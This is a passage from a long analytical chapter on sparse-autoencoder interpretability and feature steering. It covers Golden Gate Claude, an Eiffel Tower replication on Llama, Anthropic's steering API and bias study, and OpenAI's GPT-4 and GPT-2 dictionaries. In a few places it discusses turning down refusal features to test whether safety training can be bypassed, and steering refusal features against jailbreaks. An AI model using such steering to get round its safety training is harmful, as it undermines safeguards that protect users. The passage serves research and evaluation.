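After the demo closed, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat even the simple test. The Decoder reported that Anthropic separately offered interested developers a trial interface for steering. In October 2024, *Evaluating feature steering* described Anthropic's earlier steering experiments, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, as "qualitative".

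### Rare evidence or good publicity?

Anthropic argued that finding and altering features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called making the model describe itself as the bridge "good verification that the features are roughly what we think they are". The podcast Hard Fork went further. The description of its episode with the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), presents the experiment as "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models.

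The sharpest criticism came from the researcher Stephen Casper. He was criticising the paper, but much of what he said also applies to the public demo. On 5 May, before the paper came out, Casper had published ten predictions about it. In one, he gave 95% odds that Anthropic would pick a few features that seemed interpretable and test them by turning them up or down. In others, he gave odds of 25% or less to results that would make the method useful in practice, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. All ten predictions were right. Casper concluded that Anthropic was showing off "cherry-picked examples" instead of beating existing methods, and worried that the work might be better explained by safety washing, meaning research that makes a company look safer than it is.

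Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, blamed much of the hype on people who hadn't heard of steering and thought that making a model talk constantly about a bridge was a new idea, although researchers had already steered smaller models. He gave Anthropic credit for steering the largest model he had seen steered and for some imaginative, abstract features, but considered this a difference in degree, not in kind.

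Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard by asking whether the method beat the alternatives, when Anthropic was asking whether it worked at all. On cherry-picking, he reported an assurance from one of the paper's authors and pointed to the 3,000 randomly chosen features that Anthropic had published, 1,000 from each dictionary. Those pages help readers judge whether a typical feature has a clear meaning, but they don't address the objection about steering because they don't show its effects.

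Casper's objection therefore holds for the demo. Anthropic chose one feature out of millions, and the paper had already singled it out for its clear meaning. The demo gave the public real evidence about that feature, but almost none about how many others would steer the model as cleanly.

### An Eiffel Tower version with open weights

Nobody could rerun the demo on Claude, so Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, built an Eiffel Tower version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model's weights were open and other researchers had already published dictionaries for several of its layers, so Louapre could report every setting.

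| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer | 15 of 32 |
| Feature | 21576 |
| Highest activation in the dictionary's training data | 4.77 |
| Best steering strength | 8.5 |
| Method | clamping |
| Temperature (randomness in choosing tokens) | 0.5 |
| Repetition penalty (lowers the scores of tokens already used) | 1.1 |

Louapre found the best strength by trying a range of values on 50 prompts, at first adding the feature's direction instead of clamping it. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often but became much less fluent and much worse at following instructions. At higher strengths, it wrote nonsense such as "E E E E E".

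The useful range of strengths was narrow and depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

Louapre then ran 400 other prompts and compared the steered model with an unsteered one whose system prompt told it to mention the tower in every reply. The overall score for each reply was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

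$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{g_1}+\frac{1}{g_2}+\frac{1}{g_3}}$$

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. The steered model averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model. Fluency was 0.78 with steering and 1.55 with prompting. Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the Eiffel Tower than adding its direction, without making the replies worse. The lower temperature and the repetition penalty made the replies more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers together brought only a marginal further gain.

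The effect occurs in a model that anyone can inspect, but it was harder to produce than it appeared from the public demo. Steering worked best at 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation, and strengths above about four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish. Louapre couldn't explain how Anthropic had used ten times the maximum without making Claude incoherent.

The unit may partly explain this. In Llama, the best steering strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vectors. If the bridge feature's maximum were 5% of the typical length in Claude, ten times the maximum would also be half that length. Checking this would require Claude's activations and the feature's maximum, and Anthropic has published neither.

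The Llama model sometimes corrected itself too, with replies like "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when steering pushes a model away from its task. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model in the same family, explicitly broke off and restarted in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers also identified 26 features that seemed to be involved. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so they explain only part of the behaviour.

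## Anthropic's steering interface and its study of social bias

By late June 2024, Anthropic was letting a few outside developers steer Claude through the Beta Steering API, an interface that let their programs send requests to Anthropic's servers and receive the results. These testers could choose the feature and its strength, both of which Anthropic had set for users of Golden Gate Claude.

### Access and terms

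Developers had to apply through a form, which warned that Anthropic could not admit everyone and asked applicants who they were and how they would use the service. Those selected could steer "a subset of Claude's internal features" and received documentation, example code and, if there was enough demand, a Slack channel shared with Anthropic's team. In return, Anthropic asked them to share what they built and to comment on the design.

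Under the terms, testers could not use the API in production systems or customer-facing apps, and they agreed not to use steering to cause harm or "bypass Claude's ethical training". Anthropic could monitor whatever they submitted, revoke anyone's access at any time for any reason, and change or discontinue the service.

The clause about bypassing Claude's training probably ruled out some of the most useful safety tests, such as turning down a refusal feature to see whether Claude then answers dangerous requests. A tester who tried this without Anthropic's permission would have risked breaking the terms.

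Anthropic did not date the form, and no launch announcement appears to be on record. The best evidence is a developer conference talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, by the company's head of developer relations, Alex Albert (2024). Albert said that "a few beta testers" were already experimenting with a steering API, and hoped to offer it to more developers soon. He spoke on the last day of the event, which a newsletter page titled *feature steering* lists for 25 to 27 June. Testing had therefore begun by 27 June 2024, about five weeks after the feature pages appeared.

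Outside testers also seem to have published no results, and Anthropic seems not to have announced that the service ended. The form did not name a model, but Albert introduced the API while discussing the research on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the API probably steered that model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025. Access to that model almost certainly ended by then, and it may have ended much sooner.

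The interpretability company Goodfire ran its own steering interface and API, which a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* marks as deprecated in February 2026. But Goodfire had also released a dictionary for an open-weight Llama model, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could still use it in their May 2026 study, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Nobody outside Anthropic has an equivalent dictionary for Claude.

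### Experiments on a private dictionary

A steering interface makes controlled experiments possible. Suppose a tester asks Claude the same two-option question 1,000 times with a feature clamped and 1,000 times without, and Claude picks the first option 62% of the time with the clamp and 40% without it. The 22-point gap has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Only the clamp differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused nearly all of the gap. Repeating the test at several strengths would show where the effect begins and where the replies become incoherent.

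Anthropic can let outsiders steer Claude without releasing any weights. The tester sends a prompt, a feature and a strength, and Anthropic's servers change the residual stream and return Claude's reply. Bucknall and Trager discuss the general idea of using an API to give outside researchers the minimum access they need in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. That minimum depends on the research question. Steering can show that a feature changes Claude's answers, but explaining the change usually requires information that the interface hides.

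The hidden items include the feature's direction, which testers would have needed to check whether any equally large push had the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this check on the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B. When they suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 replies contained placeholder text that signals a collapse, compared with only 6 of 2,400 when they added random directions that distorted the activations equally. The damage therefore depended on which directions they changed, not just on the size of the change. Testers of Anthropic's API could at best have used unrelated features from the list as a rough control.

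As Anthropic and Albert described it, the interface also did not show a feature's activations on the tester's own text. Testers could partly work around this if the interface allowed them to clamp a feature to zero. Clamping a feature that is already off has no effect, so if the replies change, the feature must have been active somewhere in the text. But if the replies stay the same, the feature may have been off, or on without affecting the output. Testers also could not tell which tokens had activated the feature, so this method is a poor substitute for measuring specificity or sensitivity.

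Anthropic chose which features to offer but did not explain in the form how it chose them. Leaving out features that steered badly would have given testers too favourable an impression of the method, and leaving out the most dangerous ones would have prevented them from studying the features that matter most for safety.

### The October 2024 study

On 25 October 2024, Anthropic published its own measurements of steering in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers picked 29 features from the 34M dictionary that related to social bias or political ideology, or might affect them. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists all 29 with their numbers. They include features for ageism, gender roles, racism, left-wing politics, opposition to abortion, impartiality, refusal and Asian food.

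The researchers steered Claude with one feature at a time, at factors from −20 to 20, a range they called arbitrary. They did not define the unit in their post, but referred readers to a paper by Templeton and colleagues for the method. In that paper, steering strengths are multiples of the feature's maximum activation.

For each setting, the researchers ran two tests of general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical research. They estimated Claude's probability of each answer from ten samples per question. When the true probability is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but it was still visible in their charts. Reading the probabilities directly from the model would have been more precise, but they judged that it would take too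 much engineering work.

Scores on MMLU were highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised to find the same "sweet spot" for all 29 features, and PubMedQA gave a similar result. If the nine factors they tried on MMLU were evenly spaced, they were five apart, so the real limit could be anywhere between 5 and 10. If the units match those in the earlier paper, its Golden Gate Bridge example, at ten times the maximum, was outside the range that Anthropic later considered safe for Claude's abilities.

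Claude's writing could change noticeably even inside this range. Durmus and colleagues asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering it with a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude gave several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a paragraph about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

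Multiple-choice tests can easily miss damage of this kind. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that even standard checks for repetitive or truncated text detected no breakdown in some steered replies whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers found that steering refusal features in the open-weight model Phi-3 Mini made it better at resisting attempts to get round its safety training, but could also lower its overall benchmark performance.

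### Effects on bias and political answers

Anthropic's researchers then measured bias within the range from −5 to 5. They used BBQ, a set of questions designed to test whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. They also used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although a reader might have expected it to lower the score. The researchers suggest that steering made Claude overemphasize gender. They also point out that a feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, but not the direction in which it will shift the model's answers.

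The same feature increased the age bias score by 13%, more than it increased the gender bias score, although it does not necessarily activate on texts about age bias. The researchers call such results off-target effects.

Two other features, "Multiple perspectives and balance" and "Neutrality and impartiality", tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories within the usable range. Steering with "Multiple perspectives and balance" at a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. The neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, possibly because a model pushed towards neutrality sometimes declines to pick an answer even when the text makes the answer clear. The "Multiple perspectives" feature did not reduce accuracy, so its result is the most encouraging in the study.

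The effects on political answers were larger. The table gives the change in the share of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers as the factor rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a 25% decrease, so the table's figures appear to be in percentage points.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
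| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | not given | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | not given | 3.9 (direction not given) |

The first two features affected abortion answers as their labels suggest. The neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpreted as neutrality on the issue. However, a model choosing at random between two options would also reach 50%. The stable MMLU scores are evidence against general confusion, but they do not rule out guessing on political questions.

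The results in the immigration column match the feature labels less closely. The only feature on the list specifically about immigration, described as active on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, changed the answers by 3.9 points. The anti-abortion feature changed them by more than five times as much. The researchers suggest that the features' concepts may be correlated. For example, opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, so steering towards one could also increase the other.

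Some of the smaller off-target effects may be due to chance. With 29 features and 11 types of bias, the study has 319 combinations, and about 16 would pass a conventional 5% significance test even if steering did nothing. Repeating the test on new questions would show which effects are real. The researchers acknowledge that 29 features out of millions and five evaluations are too few to generalize from, and that steering the user's question as well as Claude's answer may have distorted the results.

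### Prompting had similar side effects

Durmus and colleagues also compared steering with plain instructions. They told Claude to adopt one of five positions on abortion or one of five on immigration, then asked it the questions on both topics.

| Position Claude was told to take | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
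| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Prompting Claude about abortion also changed its answers about immigration. Between the lowest and highest results, the abortion instructions moved abortion answers by 70 points and immigration answers by 35, or half as much. Steering the anti-abortion feature moved abortion answers by 50 points and immigration answers by 21.6, or 43% as much. The instructions could also have unpredictable effects, as telling Claude to strongly oppose abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than telling it to oppose abortion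 in general.

Anthropic described the comparison as limited and drew no firm conclusion about which method was better. Still, the comparison gives developers little reason to prefer steering, since writing an instruction takes much less work than training a dictionary and editing activations. Prompting had a clearer advantage in later tests on open-weight models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, improved feature steering in Gemma-2-9B by selecting better features, which raised its score on a steering benchmark at one layer to 0.546, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

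### Where a feature activates and what it causes

The most important finding for anyone relying on the public feature pages is what Anthropic calls a "disconnect" between the texts that activate a feature and the behaviour that steering it produces. The researchers chose features by looking at those texts, which were a good guide to the anti-abortion feature's effect on abortion questions but a poor guide to the immigration feature's effect. Someone who had only the feature pages could not have told these two cases apart, because the pages show no steered replies.

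The texts on a feature's page may not match its steering effect, because the encoder determines which texts appear but plays no part in the effect. The effect of a small push along a feature depends on its decoder column and on how the later layers respond to that direction, as in the attribution formula for the Kobe Bryant prompt. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so the texts are usually some guide to the effect. But the push can also change any other output that depends on the same direction, whether or not texts on that subject activate the feature.

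At a factor of 5, Anthropic was probably setting features far above their natural strengths, so some off-target effects, like the Golden Gate replies, may reveal little about the feature's normal role. Setting a feature to zero on texts where it is naturally active would test that role better.

Experiments on open-weight models support Anthropic's finding. Arad and colleagues gave features in two Gemma 2 models two scores based on the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder column most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20, and the output score measures how much steering makes the model favour those 20 tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly responded to the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and those in the middle tended to score low on both.

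For example, one early-layer feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A late-layer feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A reader choosing features by their activating texts would have picked the first and overlooked the second.

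A feature's label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top texts were chatbot-style disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. When they turned the feature up, the disclaimers became less frequent, and at an intermediate strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those replies were fully coherent, but a similar switch in a Gemma model, from disclaimers to speaking as "we", passed all their coherence checks. Testing a single strength, as the Golden Gate demo did, could miss such a change.

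Some side effects are predictable without steering, but predicting them requires data that Anthropic kept private. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, examined 300 features in each of four open-weight models. Duan measured how consistently steering each feature changed the output across different texts and how much it disturbed other features. Duan then used a statistical model to try to predict both from information available before steering, such as how densely other decoder columns clustered around the feature's direction and which other features tended to activate with it.

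These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature was active, which is closer to what a feature page displays. They were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, and the most useful predictor varied by model. Screening Claude's features this way would therefore require Claude's own decoder and activation data, and some steering results to calibrate the predictions.

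## GPT-4: a feature viewer beside a full release for GPT-2 small

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's feature pages appeared, OpenAI published *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. The company released dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with public weights, along with code for using them and a viewer for browsing their features. For GPT-4, a far larger model, it released only pages in the viewer.

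In their abstract, Gao and colleagues limit the release to "code and autoencoders for open-source models", plus the viewer. They kept that wording when the ICLR conference published the paper in 2025. They don't explain why they treated GPT-4 differently, though its weights were also secret.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's weights | public | private |
| Dictionary weights | public | private |
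| Feature pages | public | public for a small share of features |
| Who can run the dictionary on new text | anyone | OpenAI |

The same team applied nearly the same method to both models. The release is therefore a good test of what publishing the weights makes possible, though an imperfect one because a small model is also easier to study.

### Keeping the k strongest features

OpenAI's dictionaries do without the sparsity penalty that Anthropic used. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

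$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector and $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature strengths. The encoder first subtracts the fixed vector $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{pre}}$, and the decoder adds it back at the end. Training only has to minimize the squared reconstruction error.

The two-dimensional dictionary from the earlier example gives scores of 3.1, 4 and 5.06 for the bridge token before adding biases. TopK with $k$ = 1 would keep the 5.06 and drop the other two, without needing a separate threshold for each feature.

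Since the rule itself limits how many features are active, the penalty has no work left to do. Removing it also removes a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation vector lies exactly along one feature's direction and has length $a$, and the decoder column has length 1. With the penalty, training looks for the strength $f$ that minimizes

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the best strength is 4.5, so the dictionary underestimates the strength of a feature it has identified correctly.

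Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which features were active on each token and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In dictionaries trained with the penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than the ones the encoder produced. TopK dictionaries showed no such bias.

TopK is also more convenient, because researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. It discards many weak activations, which tend to fit a feature's name badly, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

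TopK gives every token the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a technical term, which the researchers think is probably not ideal. It also keeps only the strongest features, so a feature's strength can be zero even when its concept is present. The researchers suspect that TopK often cuts off the two most frequently active features in the GPT-2 small dictionaries, which track how late or how early a token comes in the text, when they would otherwise be weakly active.

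This competition makes a partial release less useful. If OpenAI had published the encoder row for a single GPT-4 feature, someone with GPT-4's activations could have computed that feature's score but couldn't have determined whether it was among the top $k$, because that requires the scores of all the other features.

### Sixteen million features from one layer

The GPT-4 dictionary takes its input from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, whereas Anthropic had chosen the middle layer of Claude. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end, where they expected many features, but not so near that its computation would mainly serve to choose the next token. They had tried the last layer of GPT-2 small and got worse results.

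OpenAI's researchers trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, split into passages of only 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. Such a dictionary is unlikely to learn features that depend on a long document or an extended conversation. The researchers acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The dictionary has 16 million features, of which 7% are dead, compared with about 65% of the 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary. OpenAI's dictionary therefore has about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's 12 million.

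Two changes to training account for most of this. The first is to start each feature's encoder row pointing the same way as its decoder column, so that the feature initially detects the same direction that it writes. The second is an extra term in the loss. After the active features have produced a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, some of the dead features (typically the 512 with the highest scores) try to reconstruct what is left over, $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If their attempt is $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$, the full loss is

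$$L=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$$

With the extra term, training keeps updating a dead feature's weights, and the feature can become active again if it learns to represent something the active features miss. This adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features died in the team's tests.

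The 7% figure shows only that the dictionary was using most of its capacity, because a feature can activate without being meaningful. The 16-million-feature dictionary also wasn't trained to convergence, because the team ran short of computing power.

More computing power would have helped slowly. The researchers fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries:

$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

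$C$ is the computing power used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. Always guessing the average activation vector would give an error of 1. Raising $C$ from one millionth to one hundred-thousandth lowers the error from about 0.27 to 0.24. The fitted curve never falls below 0.09, which may mean that part of GPT-4's activations has too little structure for any dictionary of this kind to capture, though the curve is weak evidence about amounts of computing power far larger than anyone has tried. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

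### Why 98.2% was a misleading score

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether the lost part of the activations matters. A better test is to replace the residual stream with the dictionary's reconstruction while the model runs, then measure how well the model still predicts text.

Earlier studies, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, reported the result on a scale set by two extremes:

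$$S=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{dict}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Each $L$ is a prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unaltered model, $L_{\text{dict}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction substituted, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the residual stream to zero at that layer. OpenAI's dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues reported this score in a footnote because they considered the measure misleading.

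Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure because the zero point is the loss after wiping out the residual stream, which destroys everything the model has computed so far. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss after wiping is 13 (both numbers are invented). A dictionary that raised the loss from 2 to 3 would do severe damage, cutting the typical probability of the right token by 63%, but would still score 91%. A score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of about 2.2.

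Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute can be only moderately worse at predicting text, because language models improve more and more slowly as compute grows. But the reconstruction lost the improvement that came from the last 90% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That should worry anyone hoping to use the dictionary to understand what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors, since the dictionary could have missed the relevant information.

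To its credit, OpenAI put the tenfold figure in its public announcement and left out the more favorable one. Outsiders can't check either figure, because that would require GPT-4's weights and the dictionary.

### What visitors to the viewer saw

Like Anthropic's pages, the viewer showed highlighted texts for each feature. Its homepage suggested interesting features, and an "I'm feeling lucky" button opened a random one. Where the viewer had the data, it also showed how removing a feature changed the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues direct readers to the viewer for examples of these effects, which they measured systematically on GPT-2 small.

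The announcement describes 16 million features, but visitors could open only about 0.4% of them. Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, quotes a note from the viewer: "Only 65536 features available."

If OpenAI picked these features without regard to quality, 65,536 is more than enough to judge what a typical one looks like, but far too few to look up a particular concept. If the dictionary had only one feature for flattery, the chance that it had a page would be about 0.4%. With ten such features, the chance that at least one had a page would still be only about 4%. So a visitor who searched for flattery and found nothing would have learned almost nothing about GPT-4.

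The texts were substitutes, as on Anthropic's pages. According to the same note, they came from the "uncopyrighted" version of The Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Willison explains that this version leaves out five parts of the original collection, including books and film subtitles.

The sample feature in OpenAI's announcement is labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". Of its five example texts, one is a reassurance to a toddler that nobody has only wonderful days, another is a complaint that every software system has warts, and a third is a lament about the corruption of churches. But the last expresses wonder at how vividly the brain depicts another person and includes the exclamation "What perfection!" The feature may respond to perfection as well as to its absence, which would make the label too narrow.

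Willison's favourite was feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. A charitable reader might say these share a theme of reporting to an authority. To test this, a visitor would need to write new sentences about reporting to a teacher or a tax office and check whether the feature responds, but the viewer offered no way to do that.

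OpenAI acknowledged that many features were active "with no clear pattern", or were also active on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. According to the paper, most features in the GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable to the researchers even on randomly chosen activations, but a large fraction of the random activations they examined, "especially in GPT-4", did not fit a single meaning.

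One example in the paper shows how a feature can look clearer than it is. The five texts that activate feature 63607 most strongly all mention an academy, such as the Academy of Fine Arts or a Polish university. Of five randomly chosen texts that activate it, three mention academies, and the other two are about a mathematics journal and a museum's collection of fire-fighting equipment.

Some GPT-4 features reportedly respond to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. GPT-4's features tended to be more complex than those of GPT-2 small, which makes it more regrettable that so few were open to inspection.

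OpenAI's announcement still links to the viewer, but there seems to be no recent public confirmation that it loads. The viewer's code is public, so anyone could rebuild the pages, but only with the GPT-4 examples that OpenAI hosts.

### Running new text through the GPT-2 small dictionaries

For GPT-2 small, a reader with a theory about a feature can test it in a few minutes. OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, the guide to its code, includes a short program that does the following:

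1. It loads GPT-2 small and runs it on a sentence of the user's choice.
2. It records the activations at a chosen place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 6.
3. It downloads the dictionary for that place.
4. It uses the encoder to compute every feature's strength on every token.
5. It uses the decoder to reconstruct the activations and prints the error.

An outsider cannot get past the first step with GPT-4. The files for GPT-2 small are also manageable in size. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder matrices of a dictionary with 131,072 features hold about 201 million numbers, or roughly 800 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. OpenAI published the code under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse it for almost any purpose.

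Others soon made the dictionaries easier to use. A repackaged set on Hugging Face, *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, loads with a few lines of code in SAE Lens, a popular software library for this kind of work. People who don't program can use *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* on the website Neuronpedia to browse OpenAI's features, jump to a random one, or search by running their own text through the model. The site still hosted the features in 2026. Because copies exist in several places, the dictionaries would survive if OpenAI took its own copy down.

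The published weights also let outsiders repeat OpenAI's steering experiment. Gao and colleagues used attribution, the method Templeton and colleagues had used on the Kobe Bryant prompt, to look for safety-related features in GPT-2 small. They quickly found a profanity feature. When they clamped it to negative values, the model swore much less, although it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. Outsiders can try other prompts and clamping strengths, or check whether the clamp damages the model's writing. The paper reports no comparable steering test on GPT-4.

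*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) included 96 of the GPT-2 small dictionaries in a benchmark of several hundred. The 96 cover two sizes and four places in each of the model's 12 layers. Across the benchmark, the features that accounted for the largest share of total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. This matters because explanations of the model's behaviour will often rely on these features.

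OpenAI's researchers had noticed something similar when they examined the most frequently active GPT-2 small features by hand. One was active on about 30% of tokens. Its strongest activations clearly marked the first token of a text, but its many weaker ones appeared to mean nothing.

Publication also makes mistakes easier to catch. Zhang and Wang classify the OpenAI dictionaries as the standard ReLU type, but Neuronpedia's page for one of them, *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, lists its activation function as TopK. Readers can confirm in the released code that TopK is correct.

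Published decoders also let researchers compare a dictionary's directions with those from a different method. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) searched GPT-2 small for directions along which the activations have an unusually uneven distribution, which takes much less compute than training a dictionary. They then looked for each direction's closest match in a public dictionary for the same layer. Most directions had a moderately similar counterpart, but some had almost none, so each method found structure that the other missed. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-4.

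*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) treats an earlier release by the independent researcher Joseph Bloom, rather than OpenAI's, as the standard set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Having both sets was useful because outsiders could test them side by side.

### An outside test with countries and continents

In September 2024, three months after the release, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether features in four public dictionaries, including OpenAI's and Bloom's, separate two closely related facts: which country a city is in and which continent (*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*).

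Suppose GPT-2 small is processing a sentence about Paris. The researchers set the features that seem to represent the country to the strengths they have for Tokyo. If the features separate the two facts, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Changing the continent features instead should make it place Paris in Asia but still in France. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the other.

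A training procedure picked which features to swap. The researchers ran the same procedure on plain neurons as a baseline that any useful dictionary ought to beat. To find the highest possible score, they also used distributed alignment search, which learns the best directions from examples of the correct answers. The table gives the scores for changing the country while preserving the continent.

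| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from correct answers | 94 | 94 |
| Plain neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's features | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's features | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's features (better of two dictionaries) | 59 | 44 |

OpenAI's dictionary was the best of the four, but it only matched the neurons. The 94% scores show that GPT-2 small represents the two facts separately, along directions that the dictionary did not isolate.

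The result was also more one-sided than the average suggests. At layer 1, swapping OpenAI's country features changed the country correctly 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51% of the time. Replacing the entire activation vector would also change the country nearly every time, so the features' poor score on preserving the continent is more informative.

OpenAI's dictionary did better at preserving the model's knowledge. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activations with its reconstruction and swapped nothing, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly at layer 1 and about 89% at layer 5. With Bloom's dictionary, it answered only about half correctly at layer 1.

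The study covers only two facts about 40 cities, in a model so weak that the researchers had to put five worked examples in every prompt. It shows that OpenAI's features can fail to separate related facts, but not how often they do.

Even so, it tested whether features are useful for changing how a model handles a concept, which OpenAI's own evaluation had not done. Gao and colleagues had checked, on 61 classification tasks, whether a single feature's strength could predict things like a text's language or whether a person is an athlete. Features did this better than individual dimensions of the residual stream in both GPT-4 and GPT-2 small. But a feature can track a concept well and still be a poor way to change it, as Anthropic found with its immigration feature. Chaudhary and Geiger could look for this problem in GPT-2 small without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI would have had to run the same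 test on GPT-4's 16 million features.

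## Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and the system cards: later releases from closed models

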